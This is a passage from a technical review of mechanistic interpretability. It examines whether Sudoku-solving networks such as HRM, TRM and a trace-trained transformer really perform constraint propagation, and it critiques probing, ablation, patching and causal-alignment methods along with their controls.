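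The two states also depend on each other. When Shen and colleagues froze either one, accuracy fell from 55.1% to zero. Freezing H cut changes in L's decoded grid from about 1,258 to 240 per puzzle, so L seems to revise mostly in response to new proposals from H. Freezing L had no consistent effect on H across three training runs.

Sapunov (2026), in *Universal Transformers Need Memory*, studied a recurrent transformer that applies one block up to 18 times. On one puzzle, the number of correct cells rose from 31 to 53, 60, 74 and 81. These counts resemble a grid being filled in rounds, but they do not show whether the cells became correct in the order the deductions require. Sapunov calls some attention heads "constraint propagators" because their attention patterns match rows, columns or boxes, but heads that only collect digits for bookkeeping could have the same patterns.

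### The argument that HRM guesses

Ren and Liu (2026), in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, argue that HRM does not build up its answers gradually. Its error falls smoothly from one segment to the next when averaged over many puzzles, but on a single puzzle the error often drops quickly at first, stays level for many segments, and then either falls suddenly to zero or never reaches it.

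In some failures, HRM settles at a false fixed point, a state that further updates leave unchanged although its grid is wrong. Ren and Liu examined one such point by counting repeated digits:

E = Σ max(0, n(d, u) − 1), summed over all digits d and units u

Here n(d, u) is the number of times digit d appears in unit u, and E is zero only for a valid grid. On the way from the false fixed point to the correct one, E rose slightly before falling to zero. A process that only reduced E in small steps could therefore get stuck at the false fixed point. Ren and Liu think it is premature to conclude that HRM minimizes E.

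Voting over versions of each puzzle with relabelled digits raised accuracy from 55.0% to 73.2%, and voting over ten checkpoints from the same training run raised it to 64.2%. Constraint propagation gives the same result whatever the digits are called, so a network that relied on it alone would gain nothing from relabelling. Relabelling could help if the network also guesses, because new labels might change which digit it tries first.

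HRM's failures on easy puzzles are more striking but less informative, because they probably result more from unfamiliar inputs than from the method HRM uses on hard puzzles. It can fail on a grid with a single empty cell, and it keeps the correct answer stable on only about 75% of puzzles with one cell or one row missing. A solver that used elimination would solve these easily. But the failures disappeared when Ren and Liu added partly solved versions of the training puzzles to the training data, while accuracy on the hard test puzzles rose only to 59.9%.

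The sudden drops in error are also compatible with some propagation. Conventional solvers also have to guess on these puzzles, and one correct guess can let them deduce all the remaining cells. Each HRM segment runs through 24 layers in total, so several rounds of deduction could take place between two decoded grids. Repeated digits in those grids do not rule this out, because the output layer chooses one digit per cell, and two undecided cells that could each be 1 or 2 might both show 1. Probing for each cell's remaining candidates would be more informative than looking at its top-ranked digit.

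*When Recursive Models Finish Computing* reports a related test of the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), HRM's smaller successor. The attention version solved 59.2% of 1,000 hard puzzles in its usual 16 steps and 87.5% within 512. Half of the late solutions took at least 62 steps. The puzzles that TRM never solved had a slightly lower median difficulty rating than the others, though they should have been the hardest if the late puzzles only needed more steps of steady deduction. For 99.3% of the late solutions, the high-level state changed more at the solving step than at any earlier one. Both results fit repeated attempts better than gradual progress, although the rating reflects how much a conventional solver has to guess rather than how many rounds of singles a puzzle takes.

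### How far one cell's influence reaches

In one round of elimination, a newly placed digit affects only its cell's 20 peers. Two rounds are enough to connect any two cells, because cells that share no unit have at least two peers in common. Propagation should therefore look local within one update and spread more widely over several.

Miyanishi and Morimura (2026), in *Interaction Locality in Hierarchical Recursive Reasoning*, measured how a change to one cell spreads to others by adding random noise to that cell's vector and recording how much every cell's vector changed. Their score is the share of the total change that falls within the original cell's 3×3 box. When they added noise to the high-level state and measured the change within the same cycle, the score averaged 0.374 in HRM and 0.193 in TRM over 30 puzzles, where chance would give 0.111. They conclude that the networks write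 information locally and that repeated updates combine these local changes into a broader solution.

The score is only loosely related to Sudoku's rules. It counts the 12 peers outside the box as distant, although they constrain the cell as much as those inside it. The chance value of 0.111 equals 9/81, which suggests that the box includes the noisy cell itself, so a cell that mostly affected itself would also score high. If the noise affected the cell and its 20 peers equally and left all other cells unchanged, the score would be 9/21 (about 0.43). HRM's score is fairly close to this, but many other patterns could produce the same value.

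In an appendix, Miyanishi and Morimura separate the effects of very small changes on boxes, rows and columns, and these results match the Sudoku rules better. Even a perfect match would not establish that the network makes deductions beyond the digits already placed, because a network that repaired conflicts would also pass information between cells that share a box, row or column. Adding random noise can show where a change spreads, but not whether it carries a deduction.

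### Solving time and chain length

The clearest numerical sign of propagation comes from a network that is not a transformer. *Circular Predictive Coding Unlocks Effective Depth* describes a network with no attention whose layers form a loop. The network updates its values in repeated sweeps around the loop, and the researchers read out its grid after each sweep. They also counted how many rounds of singles a reference solver needs for each puzzle. If no cell is forced, the solver receives one correct digit, which counts as a round.

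Among the puzzles the network solved, the number of sweeps increased with the number of rounds. The Spearman correlation was 0.85, where 1 would mean that both numbers rank the puzzles identically. We would expect this if the network made the deductions one after another.

However, puzzles with long chains tend to differ in other ways. The test puzzles had between 17 and 34 clues, and those with fewer clues probably had both longer chains and more cells to fill, so any iterative method might need more time for them. Comparing puzzles with the same number of clues would remove part of this effect. The correlation also leaves out unsolved puzzles. This omission matters most for long chains, because the network solved only 18% of the puzzles that took 15 or more rounds.

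A second version of the network revises its answer in up to 32 stages. It solved 85.7% of puzzles, compared with 68.2% for the first version, but its correlation was only 0.32. It solved 80% of all puzzles in the first stage, which runs for 600 internal steps, so a long chain of deductions could finish before the researchers read out the first grid. The lower correlation therefore does not show that it propagates less.

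Even a perfect correlation would only show that longer chains of deduction take the network longer. It would not show which activations hold the intermediate deductions, or whether the network represents candidate sets at all. The researchers could learn more by recording when each cell becomes correct and comparing that order with the solver's rounds within the same puzzle, where the number of clues is fixed. Probes for the candidates left after each round could then show where in the loop the network stores them.

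## What it takes to show that a network uses a decoded variable

To show that a network uses a decoded variable, researchers must intervene on that variable and find that the output changes as the proposed algorithm predicts. An accurate probe is not enough, nor is an intervention that only makes the network perform worse. *Represented Is Not Computed* (Darade and Thorat, 2026) describes transformers that solve an arithmetic task almost perfectly and whose activations contain the intermediate results of the standard formula. But the token where probes find those results most easily passes only one of the formula's inputs to the output positions.

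### From decodable to used

The argument from a successful probe to use has four steps:

1. A probe predicts the variable accurately on new inputs, so the activations contain information about it.
2. The network computes the variable because its task requires it.
3. Later layers read this information.
4. Those layers respond to the variable itself, and not to something that correlates with it.

Probe controls test only the first step. Each of the others can fail even when the probe is perfect.

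A network can encode a variable that its task does not require. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In one version, every training sentence was in the past tense, so tense could not help. A probe still identified tense with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% for a network of the same design trained on equally many sentences of mixed tense (chance was 50%). Much of this information came from word vectors trained earlier on other text. In a separate comparison, starting from random word vectors lowered the probe's accuracy from 82.5% to 61.4%. Sudoku transformers have no such vectors, but their architecture can also produce information they don't use. A transformer applies the same weights at every position, so a computation needed at one position may also run at others, where no later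 layer uses the result.

Variables correlated with the decoded one are harder to rule out. A probe for naked singles, for example, may partly measure how many of a cell's peers are filled. If later layers use that number to choose a promising cell, intervening on the probe's direction will change the output even if the network never identifies naked singles.

### Three ways to change an encoded value

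Let z be the network's activation vector at some layer and position, and let ŵ be the probe's weight vector divided by its length. The dot product z·ŵ is the coordinate of z along the probe's direction. Ablation removes that coordinate:

z′ = z − (z·ŵ)ŵ

Steering shifts the vector along the direction by a chosen amount α:

z′ = z + αŵ

Patching replaces the coordinate with its value from another run, whose activation vector is s:

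z′ = z + (s·ŵ − z·ŵ)ŵ

For example, if z = (2, 1) and ŵ = (0.6, 0.8), the coordinate is 2. Ablation gives (0.8, −0.6), with a coordinate of 0. Steering with α = 3 gives (3.8, 3.4), with a coordinate of 5. Patching from a run with a coordinate of 5 gives the same vector, but the experimenter does not have to choose α, because the network produced that coordinate on a real input.

Ablating a probe's direction sets the decoded variable to a fixed value rather than removing it. A probe of the form σ(w·z + b) then returns σ(b) for every board. In the classifier for elimination candidates described earlier, b was 10, so ablating its direction would make every digit look like a candidate. Researchers can instead set the coordinate along that direction to its average over many boards, but that is also a fixed value, and it may be one that no board produces.

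Patching also works on larger parts of a network, such as a whole activation vector, the output of an attention head, or the information passed from one position to another. Larger patches are more likely to include the relevant information, but they change more variables at once.

### Amnesic probing

Removing one direction often leaves enough information for a second probe to recover the variable. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) therefore trained a linear probe, projected out its directions and trained a new probe on what remained, repeating this until no linear probe did noticeably better than always giving the most common answer. They then ran the rest of the network on the altered activations and measured how well it still did its task.

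They applied the method to BERT's last layer, whose vectors have 768 dimensions. The table shows how often BERT still predicted the correct word after the intervention, when that word was visible in the input. Before the intervention, its accuracy was about 94%.

| Property removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | After removing as many random directions |
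|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Broad part of speech | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |

Elazar and colleagues tested six properties and found almost no correlation between how accurately a probe could decode a property and how important that property was for the task. For example, a probe could identify the start of a phrase fairly well, but removing this information did not hurt performance.

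The random control matters because removing hundreds of directions damages a network regardless of what they encode. For detailed parts of speech, removing random directions lowered accuracy by 38 percentage points. Elazar and colleagues also gave the network the correct part of speech as an extra input and retrained its output layer. Accuracy rose to 92.7%, so the missing property was enough to explain most of the loss. For grammatical relations, the same check raised accuracy to only 73.8%. The method had removed 738 of the 768 dimensions in that case, evidently taking out much other information as well.

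*How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies and colleagues, 2024) measured such side effects with separate probes. An intervention is complete if, according to these probes, the target property has changed as intended, and selective if other properties have not changed. On a grammar task in BERT, methods that removed a property were far less reliable by these measures than methods that gave it a new value.

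### Matching the algorithm's predictions

Giving a variable a new value also allows a stricter test. In *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) compare a network with an explicit algorithm. If V is one of the algorithm's variables and v a new value for it, then for every input x,

network(x, with V set to v) = algorithm(x, with V set to v)

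The experimenter sets V to v inside the network by patching in activations from an input for which the algorithm computes v. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of patches after which the network's output matches the algorithm's.

The five-clue 4×4 grid from earlier illustrates this standard. Suppose a network records which digits each unit contains and places naked singles in random order. The board has three naked singles (1 in r2c3, 2 in r2c4 and 4 in r3c3), so the network should give each a probability of 1/3. Changing the encoded fact "column 1 contains a 4" from false to true eliminates 4 from r3c1 and r4c1, which leaves only 2 in the first cell and only 1 in the second. The network should now give a probability of 1/5 to each of five placements. One of them, 1 in r4c1, is wrong because the solution has a 4 there. This predicted error would be much better evidence that the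 network uses the encoded fact than a general drop in accuracy would be.

A probe's direction may be the wrong one to patch, so Geiger and colleagues search for directions by optimizing the intervention. Their method, distributed alignment search, rotates the activation vector, replaces some of its coordinates with those from another run, and rotates it back. Gradient descent adjusts the rotation to make the outputs match the algorithm's as often as possible, while the network's weights stay fixed. In one experiment, a small network received four items and had to judge whether "the first two are equal" and "the last two are equal" were both true or both false. The search found directions for these two statements with an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%.

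Even a perfect score can leave some doubt about what a direction encodes. In a language model that judged whether one sentence followed from another, the search found an equally good match for a variable recording whether one word implied another, as "dog" implies "mammal". Closer analysis showed that the directions encoded the identities of the two words and did not store the relation between them separately.

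The search must also be restricted to simple maps, such as rotations. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under reasonable assumptions, an unrestricted nonlinear map can match any network to any algorithm, so a perfect score with such a map would not be evidence that the network uses the algorithm.

### When an intervention changes nothing

The network may have other copies of the information. If an experimenter changes the unit contents at one position in a Sudoku transformer, attention heads in later layers can still read the original clues from their tokens. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, also mention backup components, which become active only when an intervention disturbs the usual ones.

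The experimenter may also have changed the wrong direction. Geiger and colleagues give the example of a two-neuron network that outputs "true" only if both its inputs are true. Its weights rotate the inputs by 20 degrees, so each neuron's activation depends on both inputs. Suppose the first input is false and the second is true. Patching the first neuron from a run in which both are true should make the output true, but it stays false. If the experimenter first rotates the activations back by 20 degrees, the same patch works, because the network represents each input along a direction that combines both neurons.

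Probe training can favour such useless directions. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, analysed probes that predict a number by linear regression. For a direction along which the activations have variance σ² and covariance c with the target, the probe's weight is

c / (σ² + λ/n)

where n is the number of examples and λ penalizes large weights. (The formula applies to each principal component, the uncorrelated directions into which the activations divide.) Without a penalty, a direction with a covariance of 0.001 and a variance of 0.0001 gets a weight of 10, while one with a covariance of 1 and a variance of 4 gets only 0.25. With λ/n = 0.01, the first weight falls to about 0.1 and the second hardly changes.

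Emneby and colleagues tested this on a small transformer that predicts the next symbol from a process with three hidden states. Probes recovered the probabilities of these states from the transformer's activations.

| Direction | Squared error when decoding | Squared error after intervening | Angle to the directions found by search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe without a penalty | 0.00009 | 0.214 | 89.8° |
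| Probe with a penalty | 0.004 | 0.002 | 28.9° |

The more accurate probe was useless for changing the output, and testing it on new data did not reveal the problem. They chose the penalty by its effect on interventions, which gave the second probe some advantage. Their theory doesn't cover the logistic probes used for Sudoku, but it shows that a probe can decode a variable almost perfectly and interventions with it can still fail, even when the network uses the variable.

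*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) divides a language model's activations into many features. Ablating features that mattered for both the probe and the model's true-or-false answer flipped the answer much more often than ablating the same number of features that mattered only for the probe.

The location of the intervention also matters. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained two-layer transformers to close nested brackets in the right order. Probes could decode how far apart two brackets were in the nesting structure. Removing the two most relevant directions from the residual stream left accuracy unchanged, while removing two random ones lowered it by 20 percentage points. They had trained the probes on the output of the last layer. If they also removed the directions there, attention had already found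 the matching bracket, so the network no longer needed the information. When they instead removed the probe's directions from the vectors that determine attention in the second layer, the attention weight on the matching bracket fell by 0.78 to 0.89, from nearly 1. This second result is less secure because the intervention removed at least eight directions and had no random control.

### When the output changes for another reason

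The simplest alternative explanation for a positive result is that the intervention damaged the network generally. Experimenters therefore compare the effect of intervening on the probe's direction with the effect of intervening on random directions, as Rodrigues and Kang did for HRM. This control doesn't rule out all side effects, because the probe's direction may overlap with other useful variables more than a random direction does.

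An intervention can also create activations that the network never produces. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with activations that fill a disc of radius r. Taking the first coordinate from the point (r, 0) and the second from (0, r) gives (r, r), which lies outside the disc. The paper also describes a small network in which shifting activations by the average difference between two classes changes the decision as intended. For one input, the change depends entirely on a neuron that is inactive on all natural inputs of either class, so the experiment would seem to confirm a mechanism that the network never normally uses. Many conclusions still hold if later layers ignore the unnatural part of the activations, but experimenters seldom know in advance whether they do.

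The Sudoku edit described above has this problem because it records an additional 4 in column 1 without recording one in any row or box, which no valid board could produce. Also changing a matching row and box would make the edit more realistic, but it would rule out 4 in other cells, so the experimenter would have to recalculate what the algorithm predicts.

Researchers disagree about how serious the problem is when they patch a single direction. Makelov and colleagues describe a toy network that turns an input x into three hidden values, h = (x, 0, x), and outputs 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. Normally h₁ has no effect on the output and h₂ is always 0, so only h₃ carries the signal. Now take a second run with input x′ and patch its activations into the first along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2. The hidden values become

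h′ = ((x + x′)/2, (x′ − x)/2, x)

and the output is x′, exactly as if the patch had replaced h₃. In fact, the patch took the difference between the runs from h₁ and wrote half of it into h₂, where the output could read it.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in the language model GPT-2 Small. If Mary and John go to a shop and John gives someone a drink, the model should name Mary as the recipient. They searched one MLP layer for a direction that encodes which name came first. Patching that direction removed 46.7% of the model's preference for the correct name, yet replacing all the layer's activations slightly strengthened the preference. When they left out the part of the direction that the layer's output weights ignore, the effect fell to 13.5%. In the same test, the effect of a direction in the residual stream fell only from 140.7% to 127.5%, and they argue that patching there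 is less likely to mislead.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to calling such effects illusions. They show that in the toy network even h₃, the value that carries the signal, loses 80% of its effect when they leave out the part that the output weights cancel out. They also consider the search in the MLP layer a failure, because the patch there changed the predicted name in only 4.2% of cases. Makelov and colleagues had argued that one component can matter without changing the answer, because several components may share a signal.

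The h₃ example shows that the output-weight test can reject a genuine direction. The comparison with the whole layer is more convincing, because if the layer normally carried the order of the names, replacing all its activations should have transferred that order. This would not hold if the layer contained two opposing signals that cancel out, which Makelov and colleagues consider possible but unlikely.

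Finally, a direction can affect the output without any further computation. Apart from a normalization step, the output layer gives a placement p the logit u·z, where u is the vector it has learned for p. If no later layer reacts to a shift of αŵ, the logit still changes by

α(u·ŵ)

This could easily happen in a Sudoku transformer, because the output vectors that Kniazev and Fijalkow measured also reflect rows, columns and boxes. It also limits what we can conclude from Emneby and colleagues' small transformer, since they intervened just before the output layer.

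The direct effect is about the same on every board, but the effect of an elimination depends on the cell's other candidates. Eliminating 4 from r3c1 makes 2 a naked single if the candidates were 2 and 4, but not if they were 1, 2, 3 and 4. Applying the same shift to both kinds of board would help show whether the network uses the candidate or the shift only pushes the output toward one placement.

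### Encoded quotients that the output does not read

In Darade and Thorat's task, the network receives a number N below 1,000, a base B from 2 to 30 and a digit position D. It has to give the digit at that position when N is written in base B, counting from 0 on the right:

y = ⌊N / B^D⌋ mod B

For N = 345, B = 16 and D = 1, the quotient N / B^D is about 21.6. Rounding down gives 21, and the remainder after dividing by 16 is 5. The formula suggests an algorithm with intermediate results that researchers can look for with probes.

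Three ten-layer transformers correctly answered an average of 99.83% of questions about combinations of number and base not seen in training. The prompt gives N, then B, then D, so the token for D can draw on all three. Linear probes on that token recovered B^D with an R² of 1.00, where R² is the share of a quantity's variation that is predicted. They recovered the quotient, before and after rounding, with an R² of 0.96. A linear regression on the raw values of N, B and D reached only 0.25 for B^D and 0.50 for the quotients. But probes on the untrained networks also recovered these quantities, in some cases nearly as well as after training.

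Darade and Thorat first blocked attention from the output positions to the token for D, to find out what those positions take from it. Blocking it in all ten layers lowered accuracy to 32%, so the token matters. Blocking it in only the last six layers had almost no effect, so the output positions get most of the information they use from the token in the first four layers.

They then patched this route. The network processed one prompt as usual, except that whenever an output position attended to the token for D, it received the keys and values from a second prompt, the donor. Each donor differed from the original prompt in one input and had a different correct answer.

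| Input that differs in the donor | Network gives the original answer | Network gives the donor's answer |
|---|---|---|
| N | 100% | 0% |
| B | 100% | 0% |
| D | 0% | 99.84% |

If the outputs relied on the quotient at this token, changing N or B in the donor should also have changed the answer. Instead, the route transfers only the requested digit position. The test avoids several of the problems above because the patched vectors come from real prompts and the network gives a specific new answer that general damage would rarely produce.

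A further experiment makes it unlikely that redundant copies of the quotient were hiding its use. Darade and Thorat searched for a small set of attention routes that could solve most problems without the others. The resulting networks kept 28% of the possible connections between tokens and were 93.4% accurate. In these networks, the token for D received nothing from N or B, so it could not have computed the quotient. The three inputs reached the output positions mostly by separate routes.

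Darade and Thorat conclude only that the quantities suggested by the formula are not the main intermediate results carried by the routes they tested. The network might still carry out the formula, since the output positions receive all three inputs and might compute a quotient themselves. The study did not analyse how these positions combine the inputs into an answer.

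## Interventions on a transformer trained on solving traces

Kniazev and Fijalkow edited the directions in their transformer that encode which digits each unit (row, column or box) contains. They also replaced the outputs of attention heads that specialise in particular units, and of neurons that detect naked singles, with their average values. The head and neuron experiments have matched controls and show that these components do specific jobs. Editing the unit directions changes the output far more, but that experiment has no matched control, and much of the effect may bypass the network's later layers.

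### Writing a digit into its row, column and box

The first experiment adapts a method from research on a transformer trained on the board game Othello. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, pushed that transformer's residual stream along probe directions at every layer and checked whether its next move fitted the altered board. Kniazev and Fijalkow instead edited one layer at a time and based the size of the edit on the network's activations.

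They collected 300 boards at the clues-end token. On each, the network's top prediction was to place some digit d in some cell, and the next step of the trace made that placement. Let x₁ be the activation vector at the clues-end token, x₂ the vector one step later, and ŵ_S the probe direction for "d is in unit S", scaled to length 1. The edited vector is

x₁′ = x₁ + Σ (ŵ_S·x₂ − ŵ_S·x₁) ŵ_S, summed over the cell's row, column and box

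If the network relies on these directions, it should now treat d as already present in all three units and reject the placement. The target's logit averaged 16.8 before the edit.

| Edited layer | Fall in the target's logit | Top prediction changed | New top prediction legal on the original board |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.0 | 98.7% | 72.3% |
| 1 | 8.7 | 95.3% | 69.0% |
| 2 | 15.1 | 99.3% | 72.3% |
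| 3 | 23.7 | 99.3% | 76.3% |
| 4 | 24.8 | 99.7% | 72.7% |
| 5 | 22.1 | 99.7% | 65.0% |
| 6 | 21.8 | 99.7% | 59.7% |
| 7 | 19.2 | 99.3% | 60.7% |

The effect is large: at layer 4, the intervention lowers the target's logit to about −8. The change in the top prediction is little further evidence of a large effect, because a much smaller fall would often be enough to put another naked single first. Many boards have several naked singles, and the network divides its probability among them because its training traces list them in random order.

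Kniazev and Fijalkow take the share of legal predictions at layers 3 and 4 as a sign that the edited state remains coherent. But the edit only adds digits, so every placement legal on the edited board was already legal on the original. A network that followed the rules on the edited board would therefore always choose a legal placement or, if it found no single, open a guess. About a quarter of the new top predictions at these layers were not legal placements, and the published figures do not separate guesses from illegal digits. Legality is also a weak standard because it includes every elimination candidate, or about 40% of the digits in an empty cell at the start of a puzzle.

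### Controls the patching experiment lacks

Kniazev and Fijalkow report no edits along random directions. *Human Interventions as Labels* (Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe, 2026) included this control in a similar experiment on language models that ask users unnecessary questions. Resetting one coordinate along a probe's direction made the models act without asking in 72% to 100% of held-out cases, depending on the model. Doing the same along random directions changed at most one case in 74.

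Reusing this control unchanged would make the Sudoku test too easy to pass. If the vectors x₁ and x₂ are a distance D apart, their coordinates along a random direction in 576 dimensions typically differ by only D/√576, or D/24. Copying three such coordinates would move the activations by about 7% of D, so the output might hardly change simply because the edit was small. A fair control would scale the random edit to the same length as the real one.

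Another problem is that x₁ comes from the clues-end token, while x₂ comes from the next position in the trace, where the input token is the placement itself. The coordinates may therefore differ because of the token and its position as well as the board. Researchers could avoid this by adding the placement to the clues and rerunning the network up to the clues-end token, so that both vectors come from the same kind of token, on boards that differ by one digit.

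The early-layer results suggest that something besides unit contents affects the output. The unit probes become near-perfect only at layer 4, but edits along the directions from earlier layers still change the top prediction in at least 95% of cases, and the new prediction is legal about as often as after an edit at layer 4.

Other directions might also be better suited to the edit. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) distinguishes a probe's weights from the direction in which the activations of two classes actually differ. Let Δμ be the difference between the average activations with and without a digit, and Σ_W the covariance within each group. The best linear classifier under standard assumptions has the weights

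w = Σ_W⁻¹ Δμ

For example, suppose the digit's presence raises two uncorrelated coordinates by 1 each, but their variances are 1 and 10. Then Δμ is (1, 1) and w is (1, 0.1), because the classifier gives less weight to the noisier coordinate. An edit along w would change the second coordinate only a tenth as much as the first, even though the digit's presence changes both equally. Repeating the experiment along Δμ would show whether the result depends on the choice of direction.

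### The direct route to the output

The edit might also lower the target's logit directly, without any later layer reacting to it. If δ is the edit and u the target's output vector, the change in the logit has two parts, apart from the final normalization:

change = u·δ + u·Σ (f′ − f)

Here f is what each later attention or MLP block normally adds to the stream at the clues-end token, and f′ is what it adds after the edit. The first term is the direct effect, and only the second involves further computation.

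The direct effect could be substantial because the output vectors for placements of the same digit in the same row have a cosine of about 0.20, even in different boxes. If a shared component accounts for this, it makes up a fifth of each vector's squared length, so each vector has a cosine of √0.20, or about 0.45, with it. For a random direction, the cosine is typically about 0.04. If the probe direction for a row lies along the shared component, an edit along it would directly change the target's logit about ten times as much as a random edit of the same length. Kniazev and Fijalkow do not report the cosines between probe directions and output vectors, although they could compute them from the weights they already have.

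The effect at the last edited layer also points to a direct route to the logits. The layers are numbered 0 to 7 in the published results but 1 to 8 elsewhere in the paper, so "layer 7" is ambiguous. If it means the output of the last layer, no attention head or neuron comes after the edit, and the whole fall of 19.2 logits is direct. If it means the output of the seventh layer, one layer remains. Either way, the edit keeps over three quarters of its peak effect with at most one layer left to run.

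A similar experiment on Othello had a different result. In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023) edited the encoded board in an eight-layer transformer. Edits in the last two layers had no apparent effect on the network's next move, although probes in those layers were 99.5% accurate. They suggest that the network uses the encoded board mostly in its middle layers. If the edits had a large direct effect on the next move, edits in the last layers would have changed it too.

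The unit directions would still matter if their effect on the output were direct, because the output layer is part of the network. That layer might add up the evidence from row, column and box, which is enough to rank legal digits above illegal ones. But no weighted sum of unit contents can identify a naked single, and the patching results don't show whether later layers use the edited facts to find one.

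### Averaging out specialised heads

The attention heads provide cleaner evidence about elimination. Many heads in the middle layers attend mainly to one box, or to a group of three rows or columns. To see what such a head contributes, Kniazev and Fijalkow multiplied its output by the vectors in the output layer. A head that attends to columns 4 to 6 lowers a digit's logit throughout a column that already contains the digit and raises it where the digit is missing. It also slightly raises the digit's logit in the other two columns, which makes sense because the three boxes in that stack need one copy each, all in different columns.

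These contributions show what the head pushes toward, but later layers could cancel them. Kniazev and Fijalkow therefore replaced the outputs of three heads, one at a time, with their averages over 1,280 puzzles, so that the head's output no longer varied with the board. They measured the logits of illegal placements in the units the head specialises in, and in a control unit of the same type elsewhere on the board.

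| Head | Specialises in | Change in its own units | Change in the control unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 4, head 6 | Columns 4 to 6 | +1.43 | −0.17 |
| Layer 5, head 8 | Rows 7 to 9 | +1.69 | −0.22 |
| Layer 6, head 3 | Box 5 | +0.94 | −0.11 |

Illegal placements became more likely only in the units that the head reads. General damage to the network would probably have made them more likely in other units too, so the control supports a local role for the head in elimination.

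The effect is modest. An increase of 1.69 multiplies a placement's odds against an unchanged alternative by about 5.4, which matters little if the illegal placement was thousands of times less likely to begin with. Kniazev and Fijalkow tested only three of the network's 64 heads, and they do not report whether any of these ablations made the network write an illegal digit. Several heads cover some of the same units, so the others may compensate when one is ablated.

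The experiment does not connect the heads to the probe directions either. If layer 4, head 6 writes the contents of column 5 into the residual stream, ablating it should make the probes for column 5 less accurate but not those for column 1. Running the existing probes on the ablated network would test this.

### Neurons that detect naked singles

To find out how the network commits to a cell, Kniazev and Fijalkow searched the 3,456 neurons of the last MLP. For each neuron and cell, they took the neuron's average activation when the cell had exactly one candidate and subtracted its highest average for any other number of candidates. Most differences were close to zero, but 91 neurons had differences above 3. Together these neurons cover the whole board, with one neuron for each of 71 cells and two for each of the other 10.

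The output weights of these neurons are a useful check because they were not used to select the neurons. On average, a neuron's weights raise the logits of the nine placements in its own cell by 3.00 and change those of placements in other cells by about −0.02. The increase is nearly the same for all nine digits, with a standard deviation of 0.10, so the neuron promotes its cell without favoring any digit.

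The logit lens showed that, before the last MLP, the correct digit ranks first within its cell in 98.77% of cases. Adding the same amount to all nine of a cell's logits keeps that order and makes the cell more likely to be filled next.

For the ablation, Kniazev and Fijalkow used 1,000 boards with two naked singles. When the network was about to fill a cell, they replaced the activation of that cell's neuron or neurons with its average, and measured both placements in the same run.

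| Placement | Change in logit |
|---|---|
| Naked single whose neurons were averaged out | −11.4 |
| Other naked single on the same board | +0.66 |

The first placement's probability fell by 0.59. The network had divided its probability roughly evenly between the two placements, so the ablation moved nearly all of it to the other cell. The second placement is a strong control because it is of the same kind, on the same board and in the same run. If the ablation had disrupted how the network handles naked singles in general, the second placement's probability should have fallen too.

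The fall of 11.4 logits is probably larger than the increase of 3 because the two figures measure different things. The 3 logits come from the neuron's output weights alone, which give the effect per unit of activation. A neuron with an activation of 3.8 would add 11.4 logits, and activations of that size are plausible for neurons selected with a cut-off of 3. The second neuron in some cells and the final normalization may also contribute to the difference.

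### The circuit on one cell

Suppose that r5c5 is empty, row 5 contains 1, 4 and 6, and column 5 contains 2, 5 and 9. The rest of box 5 contains 3 and 8. Each of the eight digits other than 7 is already present in one of the three units, so 7 is the only candidate. According to Kniazev and Fijalkow's account, the network then fills the cell as follows:

1. By layer 4, the residual stream at the clues-end token records which digits each of the three units contains.
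2. Heads in the middle layers lower the digits that are present. Layer 4, head 6 lowers 2, 5 and 9 throughout column 5, and layer 6, head 3 lowers 3 and 8 throughout box 5. A head that reads row 5 does the same for 1, 4 and 6. All three favour 7, so it ranks first in r5c5.
3. In the last MLP, the neuron for r5c5 becomes active because the cell has one candidate left. It raises all nine digits there by the same amount.
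4. The output layer gives 7 in r5c5 a high probability. If r8c2 is also a naked single, its own neuron raises that cell too, and the two placements share most of the probability.

If the neuron for r5c5 is averaged out, 7 should still rank first in that cell, but the network should fill r8c2 instead. The ablation had this effect on boards with two naked singles.

The steps fit together well, but Kniazev and Fijalkow tested them separately. No experiment changed the unit contents and measured whether the neuron responded, or ablated a head and checked whether the neuron still detected the naked single. The neuron's activation closely follows the number of candidates, but the inputs it uses have not been identified.

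An exploratory edit on a single puzzle gives some reason to doubt that the later layers work out the consequences of such edits. The puzzle had one naked single, an 8 in r2c6. Shifting the activations after layer 4 to encode an 8 in row 2 raised the probability of other digits in r2c6, although all of them were illegal. If the later layers had worked out the consequences, they should have stopped promoting r2c6, because the edit left it with no candidates. The edit seems to have lowered the probability of the 8 without changing the choice of cell, as a direct effect on the logit would.

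### A test that would separate the two routes

Researchers could separate the direct and indirect effects by controlling which parts of the network receive the edit. To measure the direct effect, they would add δ to the final vector and keep every later head and neuron at its original output. To measure the indirect effect, they would let the later layers process the edited stream, then subtract δ just before the output layer. Any remaining change in the logits would come from those layers' changed outputs.

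Darade and Thorat used the same principle when they patched a single attention route in their arithmetic transformer. Patching it in only one layer still made the network output the donor's answer in 68% of cases. The Sudoku version would work the same way, but it would have to separate what later blocks read from what reaches the output at the same token.

The neurons let us predict something more specific than a fall in the target's logit. In the same example, suppose r5c2 can hold 3 or 7, and r5c8 can hold 2, 3, 7 or 9. Encoding a 7 in row 5, column 5 and box 5 should affect these cells differently.

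| Cell | Candidates before the edit | Candidates after the edit | Expected response of the cell's neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
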